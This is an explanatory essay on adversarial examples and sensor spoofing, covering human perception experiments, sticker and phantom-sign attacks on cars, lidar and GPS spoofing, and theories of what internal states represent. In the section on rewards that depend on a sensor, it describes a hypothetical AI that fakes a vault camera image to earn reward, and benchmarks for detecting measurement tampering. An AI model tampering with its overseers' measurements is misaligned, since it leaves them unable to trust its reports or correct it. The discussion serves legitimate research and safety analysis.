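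The two measures give very different impressions. In the tasks with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the machine on even half the images. Zhou and Firestone's method would count about 45% of people choosing labels at random as agreeing with it.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether the choice of wrong labels mattered. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, and the network called it a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess among random labels, but not alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve. They used ten such images with four labels each, so chance agreement was 25%. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% when they were plausible.

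They also chose 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the alternative labels were plausible, people agreed with the networks less often than expected by chance. For noise-like images that Dujmović and colleagues made, people agreed with the networks at chance level. People therefore seem to notice colours and shapes that narrow down the label, while the networks assign the same image one label out of a thousand with near certainty.

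### Choosing between nearly identical pictures

In January 2024 Google DeepMind announced the results of Veerabadran and colleagues' larger experiments, which used much smaller changes and no time limit. In one experiment, people saw two copies of a photograph of something such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were asked to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Because the right answer for the same pair depended on the question, people couldn't succeed just by picking the more distorted copy.

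About 390 people took part in each of three experiments of this general kind, with caps of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Averaged across all caps, they chose the network's answer about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. The effect grew with the size of the change. In the omelette experiment, at a cap of 2, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network that hadn't been used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time.

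A rate of 52% could come from very different effects on individual choices. If the change decided 4% of choices and people guessed on the rest, the rate would be 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52. A very slight bias in every choice could produce the same rate. Veerabadran and colleagues found that a few unusual pictures didn't account for the result, but we still can't tell from people's choices how strong each impression was.

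Participants didn't mistake omelettes for cats. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in DeepMind's announcement, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, that people typically felt their choices were arbitrary. When other participants classified single pictures directly, they made relatively few errors, even with perturbations capped at 16. A forced-choice test can detect a signal too weak for people to report, so a bias in those choices is much weaker evidence that people are misled than a confident misperception would be.

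### Stronger effects from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found far larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used adversarially trained ResNet50s to alter pictures, then showed them to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each. People chose from nine kinds of animal, including dogs, birds and crabs. In the main comparison, the largest changes designed to hide the original category stopped people from reporting it about 90% of the time. The largest changes aimed at a particular category made people choose it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

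Changes of the same size generated using an ordinary ResNet50 had almost no effect on people. Blending in part of a photograph of the target category didn't work at that size either. The results with adversarially trained networks held for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so they don't depend on very brief glimpses. However, people typically needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did for a similar effect.

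Gaziv and colleagues limited the total distance between the original and altered pictures to 30, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1. If the change were spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values, each would change by 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077, or about 20 of 255 steps. A distance of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but large enough to add visible animal features.

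It isn't clear that people were wrong. If the change has drawn enough of a bird over a dog, "bird" may be a reasonable description of the new picture. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by using changes that didn't alter the answer of a person with unlimited time. For larger effects, the original label isn't an adequate standard, as Bartoldson and colleagues' altered horse also showed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports informally that changes within a cap of 8 that fooled one robust system often also affected what people saw, but it includes no controlled experiment.

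*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used brain scans to study networks that predict activity in brain areas responsive to faces, bodies and scenes. Small changes to the input revealed brain-like directions in the robust networks but not in ordinary ones. According to the paper, nobody knows how these targeted patterns affect brain activity itself.

### Where people and robust networks disagree

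Gaziv and colleagues' results might suggest that robust networks divide pictures into categories much as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this by making pictures on which two robust classifiers disagree. They adjusted the inputs to an image generator to

minimise −log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

Here x is the generated picture, f₁(A | x) is the first classifier's probability for one label, such as "lion", and f₂(B | x) is the second's for another, such as "race car". The sum is lowest when each classifier gives its own label a probability near 1. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

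The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be about 50%, because every answer matches one of the two disagreeing classifiers. But one classifier could have matched people more often than the others, and none did, even on pictures where all ten people agreed. Other people's majority answers predicted an individual's choice at least 85% of the time.

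Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that hadn't been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers didn't agree with people noticeably more often. The pictures came from a search for disagreements between networks, so these figures don't apply to ordinary photographs. But they show that a network can be used to make changes that strongly influence people even though its category boundaries differ from theirs.

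People also disagree among themselves about unclear pictures, so there is no single human answer against which to judge a classifier on them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated nearly 20,000 ambiguous digits, for instance by steering one network's answer towards "3" and another's towards "7", and collected answers from 246 people. Training one network further on these answers raised the correlation between its uncertainty about a picture and people's disagreement over it from 0.08 to 0.74. Wei and colleagues then adapted networks to individual participants and used them to generate digits that pushed two people towards different answers more successfully than a random baseline.

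### Which features do people and networks share?

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared bias to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. They found some evidence that edges matter. When people compared a picture altered using a vision transformer with one altered using a convolutional network, they more often judged the transformer's picture to be closer to the target. The transformer's changes contained stronger edges, but edge strength correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16).

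The method of attack affects how far this conclusion extends. Elsayed and colleagues attacked several networks at once, as did Veerabadran and colleagues in their main experiments, which favours features those networks share. Gaziv and colleagues' ordinary attack used one network and barely affected people. Some adversarial changes therefore contain features that people can use, but many may exploit peculiarities of a single network, as Nakkiran's were designed to do.

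Even when people and a network respond to the same feature, they can give it very different weight. Someone who picks the more cat-like of two omelettes still sees an omelette, because the rest of the picture outweighs the faint signal. In the network, the same signal can determine the label. The experiments measure people's choices, so they can't show whether the signal produced a brain state that represents a cat or one that represents only a pattern that often accompanies cats.

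## What happens when a sensor is deceived?

In the experiments on people and classifiers, the altered picture always arrived intact, so any mistake came from how the person or network interpreted it. Cars, ships and aircraft can also go wrong earlier, when a sensor receives a false signal. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) defines a spoofing attack as "the injection of a deceiving physical signal into a victim sensor". Such an attack may make a car brake for an obstacle that doesn't exist, as an adversarial example could, but it can succeed even if the classifier has no weakness.

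### Where the falsehood enters

A false answer can start at any of four points between the world and the classifier's output.

| Where the falsehood enters | Example | What is still accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | A roadside screen shows a picture of a stop sign | The camera's image of the screen |
| The signal | A laser imitates the reflection from a wall | The sensor's timing of the light it receives |
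| The sensor's reading | Electrical interference adds points that no light produced | The light that reaches the sensor |
| The classifier's internal state | A feature adversary made from a car photograph produces a dog's late state | The pixels of the altered photograph |

A spoof is perfect if the false signal produces the same reading as a real obstacle would. A classifier that receives only this reading can't tell the two situations apart, just as a detector can't distinguish two images if it receives the same internal state for both. If one in a hundred such readings comes from a spoof, then without another source of information, the most accurate policy is to answer "obstacle" every time and be wrong once in a hundred.

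An adversarial example leaves more room for improvement. The altered photograph and an ordinary photograph of the target class have different pixels, and the classifier receives this difference but discards it or gives it too little weight. A better classifier could use it, as people usually do.

We can learn only a limited amount from spoofing about what a classifier's states represent. A perfect spoof would deceive the system whether its states are about obstacles or laser reflections, so we can't tell from the error alone which of the two they are about. Philosophers call this question the distality problem.

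Real attacks often combine a physical change to the scene with an adversarial example. A sticker on a stop sign changes the scene, but the sign is still real and the camera records the sticker accurately. If the car then misses the sign, the sticker was only a way to get an adversarial example to the classifier.

### Pictures and stickers on the road

A picture of a stop sign comes closer to a true spoof, at least for a single camera. In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into a McDonald's advertisement for half a second. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a road on their campus, as a stand-in for a digital billboard. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the road. The demonstration did not measure how often the attack would work.

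Nassi and colleagues call such an image a phantom, because it has no depth. The car's depth readings conflicted with its camera image, and the car acted on the camera image. The classifier arguably classified the picture correctly, since the picture did contain a stop sign. The classifier's state was true if it was about a red octagon with the right letters, but false if it was about a sign that governs the road.

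Two years earlier, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) described how stickers on the road led a Tesla into the oncoming lane. The researchers had first tried to make the car miss a real lane line, but succeeded only with patches around the line so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The lab suspected that real lines were hard to hide because Tesla had trained the network on many broken or partly covered ones.

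The researchers then tried to create a false lane line by placing a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The car detected the stickers as a continuation of its lane line and steered towards the wrong side of the road. A network that has learned to recognise worn lane lines may detect a line from very little evidence, which could make real lines harder to hide but false ones easier to create.

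The lab found that in this test the car steered using only what its camera system recognised as lanes. It argued that a check for lanes leading into oncoming traffic could have prevented the error. Tesla replied that this wasn't a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. In that reply, Tesla addressed the danger to the driver but didn't explain the recognition error.

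The lab attacked the classifier behind Tesla's automatic wipers in two ways, first inside the car's computer and then through the camera. In the first test, the researchers replaced the camera's image before it reached the network. A change that people could hardly see raised the network's score for rain from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the wipers started. Because the researchers couldn't change every pixel of a real scene, they later showed the camera a pattern on a television, which also started the wipers. Tesla objected that drivers wouldn't encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen.

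*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years to find out how general such results are. They used stickers meant to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs.

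Wang and colleagues drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, starting about 50 metres away. They reproduced three published attacks, each designed on two publicly available networks. Not every car recognised both signs, so there were five pairings of car and sign, which gave 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 combinations. They ran each three times.

Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three runs, and the rest never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. An attack can evidently be reliable against one product, but its success on one car is weak evidence that it will work on another.

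Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars kept a record of signs after they were removed. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, removed it, and waited up to a minute. When the car drove past the place where the sign had been, its display still responded as if the sign were there. The record can't be about the current pixels, since the sign is no longer in view.

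This memory makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to work every time the car might detect the sign. Suppose the car could detect the sign at ten moments, and an attack has an independent 80% chance of hiding it at each one. The chance of hiding it all ten times is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But a false sign has to fool the car only once. If it has an independent 20% chance of doing so at each moment, its overall chance of success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

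Wang and colleagues suggest memory as one possible reason the attacks mostly failed. It can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without such a memory resisted every attack and the only car the attacks fooled had one.

### False laser returns

Many self-driving cars also use lidar, which measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. If a reflection arrives after a time Δt, the distance is

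d = cΔt / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. A reflection after 200 nanoseconds means that something is 30 metres away. If a false pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor places a point at 15 metres. The sensor has timed the light correctly, but the light didn't come from its own pulse. Many such points make up a point cloud, in which a detector looks for cars and people.

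Early attacks on lidar could add only about 200 false points, whereas a real car close ahead produces about 2,000. Like adversarial examples, these attacks exploited a weakness in the detector, which would accept a suitable small pattern of points as a car. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) added more than 6,000 points to the readings of an older sensor, the VLP-16, and arranged them in the shape of a car or a person. With that many points, an attacker can imitate the whole object and doesn't need a weak detector.

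Even this spoof wasn't perfect. Individual points were typically off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres from one frame to the next. Real cars don't jitter like that, so a system that compares frames might detect the difference.

Newer sensors also make it much harder to draw a chosen shape. Sato and colleagues compared this kind of attack on seven models, and it worked only on the VLP-16. Some newer models vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker can't predict where a false point will appear. In simulations, this cut the success rate of adding a fake car from at least 88% to at most 34% for most detectors. Other sensors use pulse fingerprinting, which means they check their returning pulses for a distinctive pattern. The patterns in current use are simple, and in simulations they lowered the success rate by only about 3% on average.

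An attacker can hide an object by disrupting the real returns, without creating a fake one. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested this in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, on a private road with a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane, and the attack came from the roadside, up to 110 metres from the car. The table gives results at 60 km/h for two newer sensors, each with its own detector.

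| Distance from car to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: hidden by attack | Livox Horizon: detected without attack | Hesai AT128: hidden by attack | Hesai AT128: detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |

The Livox results are strong, because the pedestrian stayed hidden until about 20 metres away, which is roughly the car's braking distance at that speed. The short-range results for the AT128, which uses pulse fingerprinting, are harder to interpret, because at 20 to 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack.

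Sato and colleagues also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, a widely used open-source system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable model of a car, but under attack it drove into the model at a test speed of up to 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that existed only in the lidar's readings and stayed there while the attack continued. The object detector in these tests simply grouped nearby points into clusters, so a crash of this kind doesn't require a neural network with peculiar internal states.

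These attacks send false light to the sensor. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) instead used electromagnetic interference to disturb the sensor's electronics, corrupting its readings directly. The researchers tested five commercial lidars. They could hide an object from five metres away, switch some sensors off, and add more than 16,000 false points to a VLP-16's readings.

False readings can affect more than object detection. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) studied attacks on software that uses lidar to work out where the car is. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar attacks, includes systems that combine several frames. Memory made it harder to hide a traffic sign, but in these systems it can also retain false points from one moment and cause further errors later.

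### False positions at sea and in the air

Deceived sensors already cause trouble every day in satellite navigation. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals from several satellites. The signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive so weak that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming overwhelms them with noise, so the receiver can't calculate a position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits. *From Hormuz to the cockpit* (Kassas, 2026) explains that a spoofed receiver appears to work normally while giving a false position or time. Criminals have used spoofing to steal two truckloads of tequila.

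*Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, navigation systems on nearby ships showed the ships at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Ships also broadcast their GPS positions to one another to avoid collisions, so one deceived receiver can give false information to every vessel nearby, even if the other vessels' receivers work properly.

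On aircraft, a false position can set off the warning "Terrain ahead. Pull up!" at a safe altitude. The warning system may be working as designed, because the aircraft would be in danger if the position were right. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, also cites a 2026 guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration that describes map shifts, in which the aircraft's position on the cockpit screen moves miles from its real path. The president of an international pilots' federation feared that pilots would stop trusting terrain warnings. If they did, they might ignore a real one even after the spoofing stopped.

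Official figures cover only parts of the problem. The Indian government confirmed 1,951 cases of GPS interference between November 2023 and November 2025 (Shukla, 2026, *GPS Jamming Explained*). The UN Institute for Disarmament Research estimates that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024 (Gaur, 2026, *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*). A measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm recorded 11 cases of jamming or spoofing in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 30 in part of 2026 (Dagens PS, 2026, *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön*).

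Companies publish much larger counts. SkAI Data Services, which tracks flights, reported that interference affected around 900 flights a day in April 2026. Windward, which analyses shipping, counted more than 1,100 affected ships around the Gulf on 28 February alone, while Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 between that day and 3 March, so the two firms probably use different definitions or data. For the third quarter of 2026, Windward reported an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide and 124,235 affected vessels, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (2026).

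Interference has clearly grown, but many of these counts combine jamming with spoofing, so we can't use them to determine how often a receiver gave a false position rather than none.

Sweden's maritime authority recommends that ships have at least two independent ways to find their position, such as radar, landmarks and a compass. In October 2026 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency also told mariners to practise finding their position without satellites.

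### Checking one sensor against another

A second sensor can expose a spoof that the first cannot detect. Suppose 1% of the places a car checks contain an obstacle. The car's lidar detects 99% of obstacles and gives a false alarm at 0.1% of empty places, while its camera detects 95% and gives a false alarm at 1%.

The odds of an obstacle start at 1 to 99. A lidar hit is 990 times as likely with an obstacle as without one (0.99/0.001), which raises the odds to 990 to 99, or 10 to 1. The probability of an obstacle is then 10/11, or about 91%.

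Now suppose the camera detects nothing. This has a probability of 0.05 with an obstacle and 0.99 without one, so it multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.99, or about 0.051. The odds of an obstacle fall to about 0.51 to 1, a probability of 34%. An obstacle remains fairly likely despite the camera's reading because the lidar is so reliable.

That reasoning assumes a 0.1% false-alarm rate, which covers accidental errors but not attacks. Suppose there is some chance that an attacker forces a lidar hit whether or not an obstacle is there. The probabilities then change as follows.

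| Chance of a forced lidar hit | Obstacle, given a lidar hit | Obstacle, given a lidar hit and a camera miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 34% |
| 1% | 48% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.05% |

In the last row, the lidar always gives a hit, so the hit carries no information and only the camera's evidence counts. Even a 1% chance of an attack removes most of the lidar's value, because attacks would then cause about ten times as many false hits as accidental errors do.

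The possibility of an attack doesn't always justify ignoring the lidar. A needless stop is usually less harmful than hitting someone, so it may be right to brake even if the probability of an obstacle is only 4.4%. The calculation also has to work for attacks that hide obstacles. If the camera detects an obstacle but the lidar doesn't, a car that trusts its lidar calculates a probability of about 1%. If an attacker may have blinded the lidar, the car should rely on the camera alone, which gives 49%.

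Multiplying the two pieces of evidence in this way is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent, and an attacker can try to make the errors agree. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles* describes an attack on cars that combine lidar with a camera. Such a car can normally recognise false lidar points that are far out of place in the camera's view, but carefully placed points can pass the check. When sensors disagree, the designer still has to decide which one the car should follow. The Tesla that stopped for the advertisement had depth sensors but still treated the sign as real.

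### Rewards that depend on a sensor

The same problem can arise in training an AI system, except that the system itself may learn to deceive the sensor. In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrate this with an imagined AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. People watch through a camera and reward the AI when the diamond appears safe. The AI could stop a thief, or it could let the thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. It would receive the same reward in both cases if the camera images were identical.

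Suppose that protecting the diamond works 90% of the time and faking the camera image works 99% of the time. Training on the image then favours faking, even though nobody intended it. More cameras would make faking harder, but training would still reward any method that satisfies all of them. A fake that did so would resemble an attack that places false lidar points where the camera won't contradict them.

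One could instead train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only when they can tell what happened. In those cases, an AI that answers from its own information about the diamond would do well, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude. Their answers would differ only when someone has tampered with the camera in a way people can't detect. A classifier's training labels are similarly ambiguous between dogs and the features that usually accompany them.

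*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turned this worry into a test for language models. Each example describes a situation in text and includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When every measurement is positive, a detector has to decide whether the outcome was real or whether tampering produced the measurements. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of its four datasets but still made errors. For future work, the paper recommends training an AI that takes actions and measuring its success more directly.

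Some of these methods use the model's internal states to tell whether the camera image is faked. An AI that arranged the fake has information about its own actions as well as the image, so its internal states may differ between the real and faked cases even when the images don't. If the model received only the image, a perfect fake would leave no difference to detect.

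## What settles what an internal state is about?

A feature adversary made from a photograph of a car can produce a late state in the classifier that normally occurs for photographs of dogs. We can call this the dog state without assuming that it is about dogs. If it is about dogs, it is false of the car, but if it is about a faint pattern that the alteration added, it is true. Philosophers have proposed several theories of what makes a state about one thing rather than another, mostly with animals and people in mind, and these theories imply different answers in this case.

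A theory of content has to allow for error, since most philosophers in this debate hold that a state that could never be false wouldn't represent anything. It should also explain content in terms of something that doesn't already have content, such as causes or history. Saying that the dog state means "dog" because people read it that way isn't enough, since people's thoughts already have content.

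### What the state correlates with

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. Dogs cause the dog state, but so does the altered car, so the state means "dog or altered car" and is true of the car. Each mistake would add an item to the list, and the state would never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The person's state can't mean "cat" unless the theory excludes the paper from what the state represents, so explaining what a state means and explaining how it can be wrong are the same task.

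Fred Dretske's informational theory starts from a stricter relation, which he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if

P(C | R) = 1

under certain background conditions. While only people ring the doorbells in a neighbourhood, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels ring them, it no longer does. Dretske then proposed that a state represents what it was recruited to indicate, for instance during learning. That allows for error, because the squirrels may arrive after the recruitment is over. If the dog state occurred only for dogs during training, the altered car is like a squirrel at the door, and the state is false of it.

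Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes a dilemma for this theory. If a state must indicate its content perfectly, the theory gives it a definite content but an unrealistic account of learning, since learners make mistakes throughout. If a weaker correlation is enough, the state correlates with many things at once, and the theory doesn't determine which of them it is about.

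Suppose the dog state occurred for 1,000 training photographs, of which 970 showed dogs, 990 showed furry animals and all 1,000 contained a certain texture. On the strict reading, the state indicates the texture but not dogs. This gives the feature view little support, because some property will always correlate perfectly with the state, even if it is only the property of being an image that puts this network into this state. The altered car has that property too, so error is again impossible. On the weaker reading, dogs, furry animals and the texture are all candidates.

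Comparing different networks doesn't settle whether a state is about dogs or fur. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large models increasingly treat the same inputs as similar because they are all converging on the structure of the same reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that such agreement can't determine what the states are about, since two networks that both responded to fur would match as closely as two that both responded to dogs. They also cite later work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance agreement. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the reported agreement disappeared.

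### What the state was selected to do

Teleosemantic theories tie content to function, in the sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but they were selected for pumping because that is what helped ancestral animals survive. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. On these theories, misrepresentation is the same kind of failure.

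On a strict version of the theory, the function must come from a history of selection. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a man. The duplicate has no evolutionary history, so the strict version oddly implies that its states aren't about anything. Landau and Keren describe Nicholas Shea's more relaxed view, on which functions can also come from learning or design. The duplicate's states would then acquire content as it learned from its successes and failures.

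Shea's version suits artificial networks, and it distinguishes the collisions in Sabour and colleagues' untrained networks from those in trained ones. The untrained networks' states had not been selected for any task, so they had no function and misrepresented nothing. Training does select a network's states, so the same collision in a trained network could be a misrepresentation.

### The toad and the red earthworm

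It is harder to say which content a selection history gives, and philosophers have argued about this mostly using the example of toads and frogs. A toad snaps at small strips that move along their own length, as a worm does. Collier (2018) describes the circuit responsible in *Seeing Past Causes*. One group of cells excites the T5.2 cells in the toad's midbrain and another inhibits them, and the balance makes the T5.2 cells fire for worm-shaped moving things. They also fire for a distasteful red earthworm that isn't toad prey, and the toad tries to catch it.

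On Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual state is about the cause that the system was selected to respond to. The toad's eyes and brain have never been sensitive to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favored them for responding to it. The toad's state is therefore about a small, elongated thing moving along its length, and it is true of the red earthworm.

Ruth Millikan looks at what uses the state and asks what had to be true for that use to help the animal's ancestors. Snapping fed them only when food was there, so on her view the state is about food, and it is false of the red earthworm.

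Both answers face objections. Millikan's theory seems to make contents too specific, because an infected fly wouldn't have helped a frog either, and neither would a healthy one if a crow was standing nearby. Paul Pietroski raised a different objection using an invented animal, the kimu. A mutation lets kimus detect red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorfs, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan's theory implies that the kimu's state is about the absence of snorfs, but a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorfs to reach a red flag, and it may never have seen a snorf before. Millikan accepts the implication, while under Neander's theory the state is about red.

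Collier objects that Neander's theory explains how the circuit works but not why it makes sense for the toad to snap. Snapping makes sense if there is prey. He prefers a theory on which the state has the function of varying with both the shape and the prey, and so has both contents. The state would then correctly represent the red earthworm's shape but misrepresent it as prey. That seems a fair description of the toad, though it means giving up hope of a single answer to what the state is about.

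The same question applies to the classifier's dog state. On Neander's approach, that state would be about whatever combination of features the earlier layers were selected to respond to, while on Millikan's it would be about whatever made the answer "dog" successful.

### Why the worm and not the retina?

Everyone in that argument assumes that the toad's state is about the thing in front of the toad, rather than the pattern of light on its retina. The worm affects the toad's cells only through that pattern, so if evolution selected the circuit for responding to worms, it also selected it for responding to worm-shaped retinal patterns. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, separates this distality problem from the question of which property the state attributes to the worm.

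Dretske's example is a case of sensor spoofing. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them along the earth's magnetic field, down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. When this happens, the internal magnet's state is false if it is about where the mud is, but true if it is about the direction of the local magnetic field.

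Neander's solution relies on an asymmetry. The toad responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to worms, but not the reverse. But Peter Schulte found that this test can pick out too distant a cause. He imagined insects that turn red after eating potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because they needed potassium. The toad then responds to the colour as a means of responding to the potassium, so its state would be about potassium rather than the surface property that Neander wants perception to represent.

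Schulte appeals instead to perceptual constancy. A tennis ball looks about the same size as it flies towards us, although its image on the retina grows. If a state stays the same while the retinal pattern varies widely, it can't be about any one pattern, and the ball is the obvious candidate. Schulte also requires the content to be the most natural, or least disjunctive, of the state's normal causes, which rules out a long list of patterns ("this one or that one or that one"). If several causes are equally natural, he chooses the nearest, which gives red rather than potassium.

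Garson makes three objections. First, Dretske had already given the argument from constancy for any system that reaches one state by several routes, such as a sight and a sound, so nothing justifies restricting it to constancy within one sense. Second, nothing supports the naturalness requirement except that it gives the desired answer. Third, the choice between red and potassium concerns which property the state attributes to the insect, so it isn't a distality problem.

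Garson prefers Dretske's solution. A kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound can learn to detect them by smell too. No fixed list of sensory patterns can give the content of the rat's internal state for snakes, because the list can always grow, and the snake is what the patterns have in common. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops when the animal dies, which fixes the list. Garson answers that the state's function is to respond to whatever patterns learning links to it, rather than to any particular list.

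Image classifiers meet some of these conditions. A state in a late layer can stay much the same while a dog's size, position and lighting change. This is a kind of constancy, so on Schulte's theory the state could be about something beyond the pixels. Dretske's solution is harder to apply because, once training ends, an ordinary classifier can't recruit new patterns, and the set of images that produce the dog state is fixed. If Garson's answer to Loewer is right, this may not matter, because the state's function would come from past learning.

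The distality problem also shows that "the state is about fur" can mean two things. The state may be about a furry surface in the world, just as the toad's state, on Neander's account, is about a real moving object, or it may be about a furry texture in the picture. A photograph of a poster of a furry dog has the texture, but there was no fur in front of the camera.

### What does training on labelled images select for?

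On a teleosemantic theory, the next step is to ask what the dog state did during training that caused the network to keep it. It lowered the loss, the number that measures the classifier's error, but so did every other state that training preserved, including the one for trucks. The answer therefore has to specify how the dog state lowered the loss.

During training, fur and ears in the picture produced the state, which raised the score for "dog". That score agreed with the label, so the loss fell. The training history alone doesn't settle which of these steps the state is about. Biological traits raise the same difficulty. A gene in an antelope may change its haemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen, and the antelope can then move to higher ground and find better grass. The gene was selected for all of these effects, so its history alone doesn't pick out one of them.

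Dogs have a weaker place in this chain than food has in the toad's history. If someone had replaced every dog with a perfect model before taking the photographs, and the annotators hadn't noticed, the pixels and labels would have been the same, and so would every adjustment to the weights. If someone had replaced the toad's worms with perfect plastic models, the toad would have starved. Training adjusts the weights to make the classifier's output match the label, even when the label is wrong. If annotators had labelled 20 wolves "dog", the dog state would have lowered the loss by responding to them.

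The content that best fits Millikan's approach may be "a picture that annotators label 'dog'". One can reply that dogs also have a real part in the history, because they caused both the pictures and the labels, which annotators wrote because they saw dogs. But dogs caused the labels only through the annotators' ability to recognise them, so the state would owe some of its content to the annotators. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the right causal history can connect a model's states to the world, and that human feedback on a language model's answers can supply one. They add that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for this connection, so training a classifier on photographs of dogs doesn't settle whether its state is about dogs.

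The verdict on the altered car also depends on whether the attack adds a faint pattern that is useful for classification, like those Ilyas and colleagues described, or exploits a quirk of one network, as Nakkiran's attack did.

| Theory | Attack adds a useful faint pattern | Attack exploits a peculiarity |
|---|---|---|
| The state is about whatever causes it | True of the car | True of the car |
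| Neander's approach | Possibly true of the car | False of the car |
| Millikan's approach | False of the car | False of the car |

On Neander's approach, the state may be true of the car if training selected the earlier layers for responding to that faint pattern. It may not be, because its content could also include fur and ears, which the car lacks. A peculiarity that never helped lower the loss can't be part of what the layers were selected to respond to. On Millikan's approach, the label "dog" would be wrong for the car in both cases.

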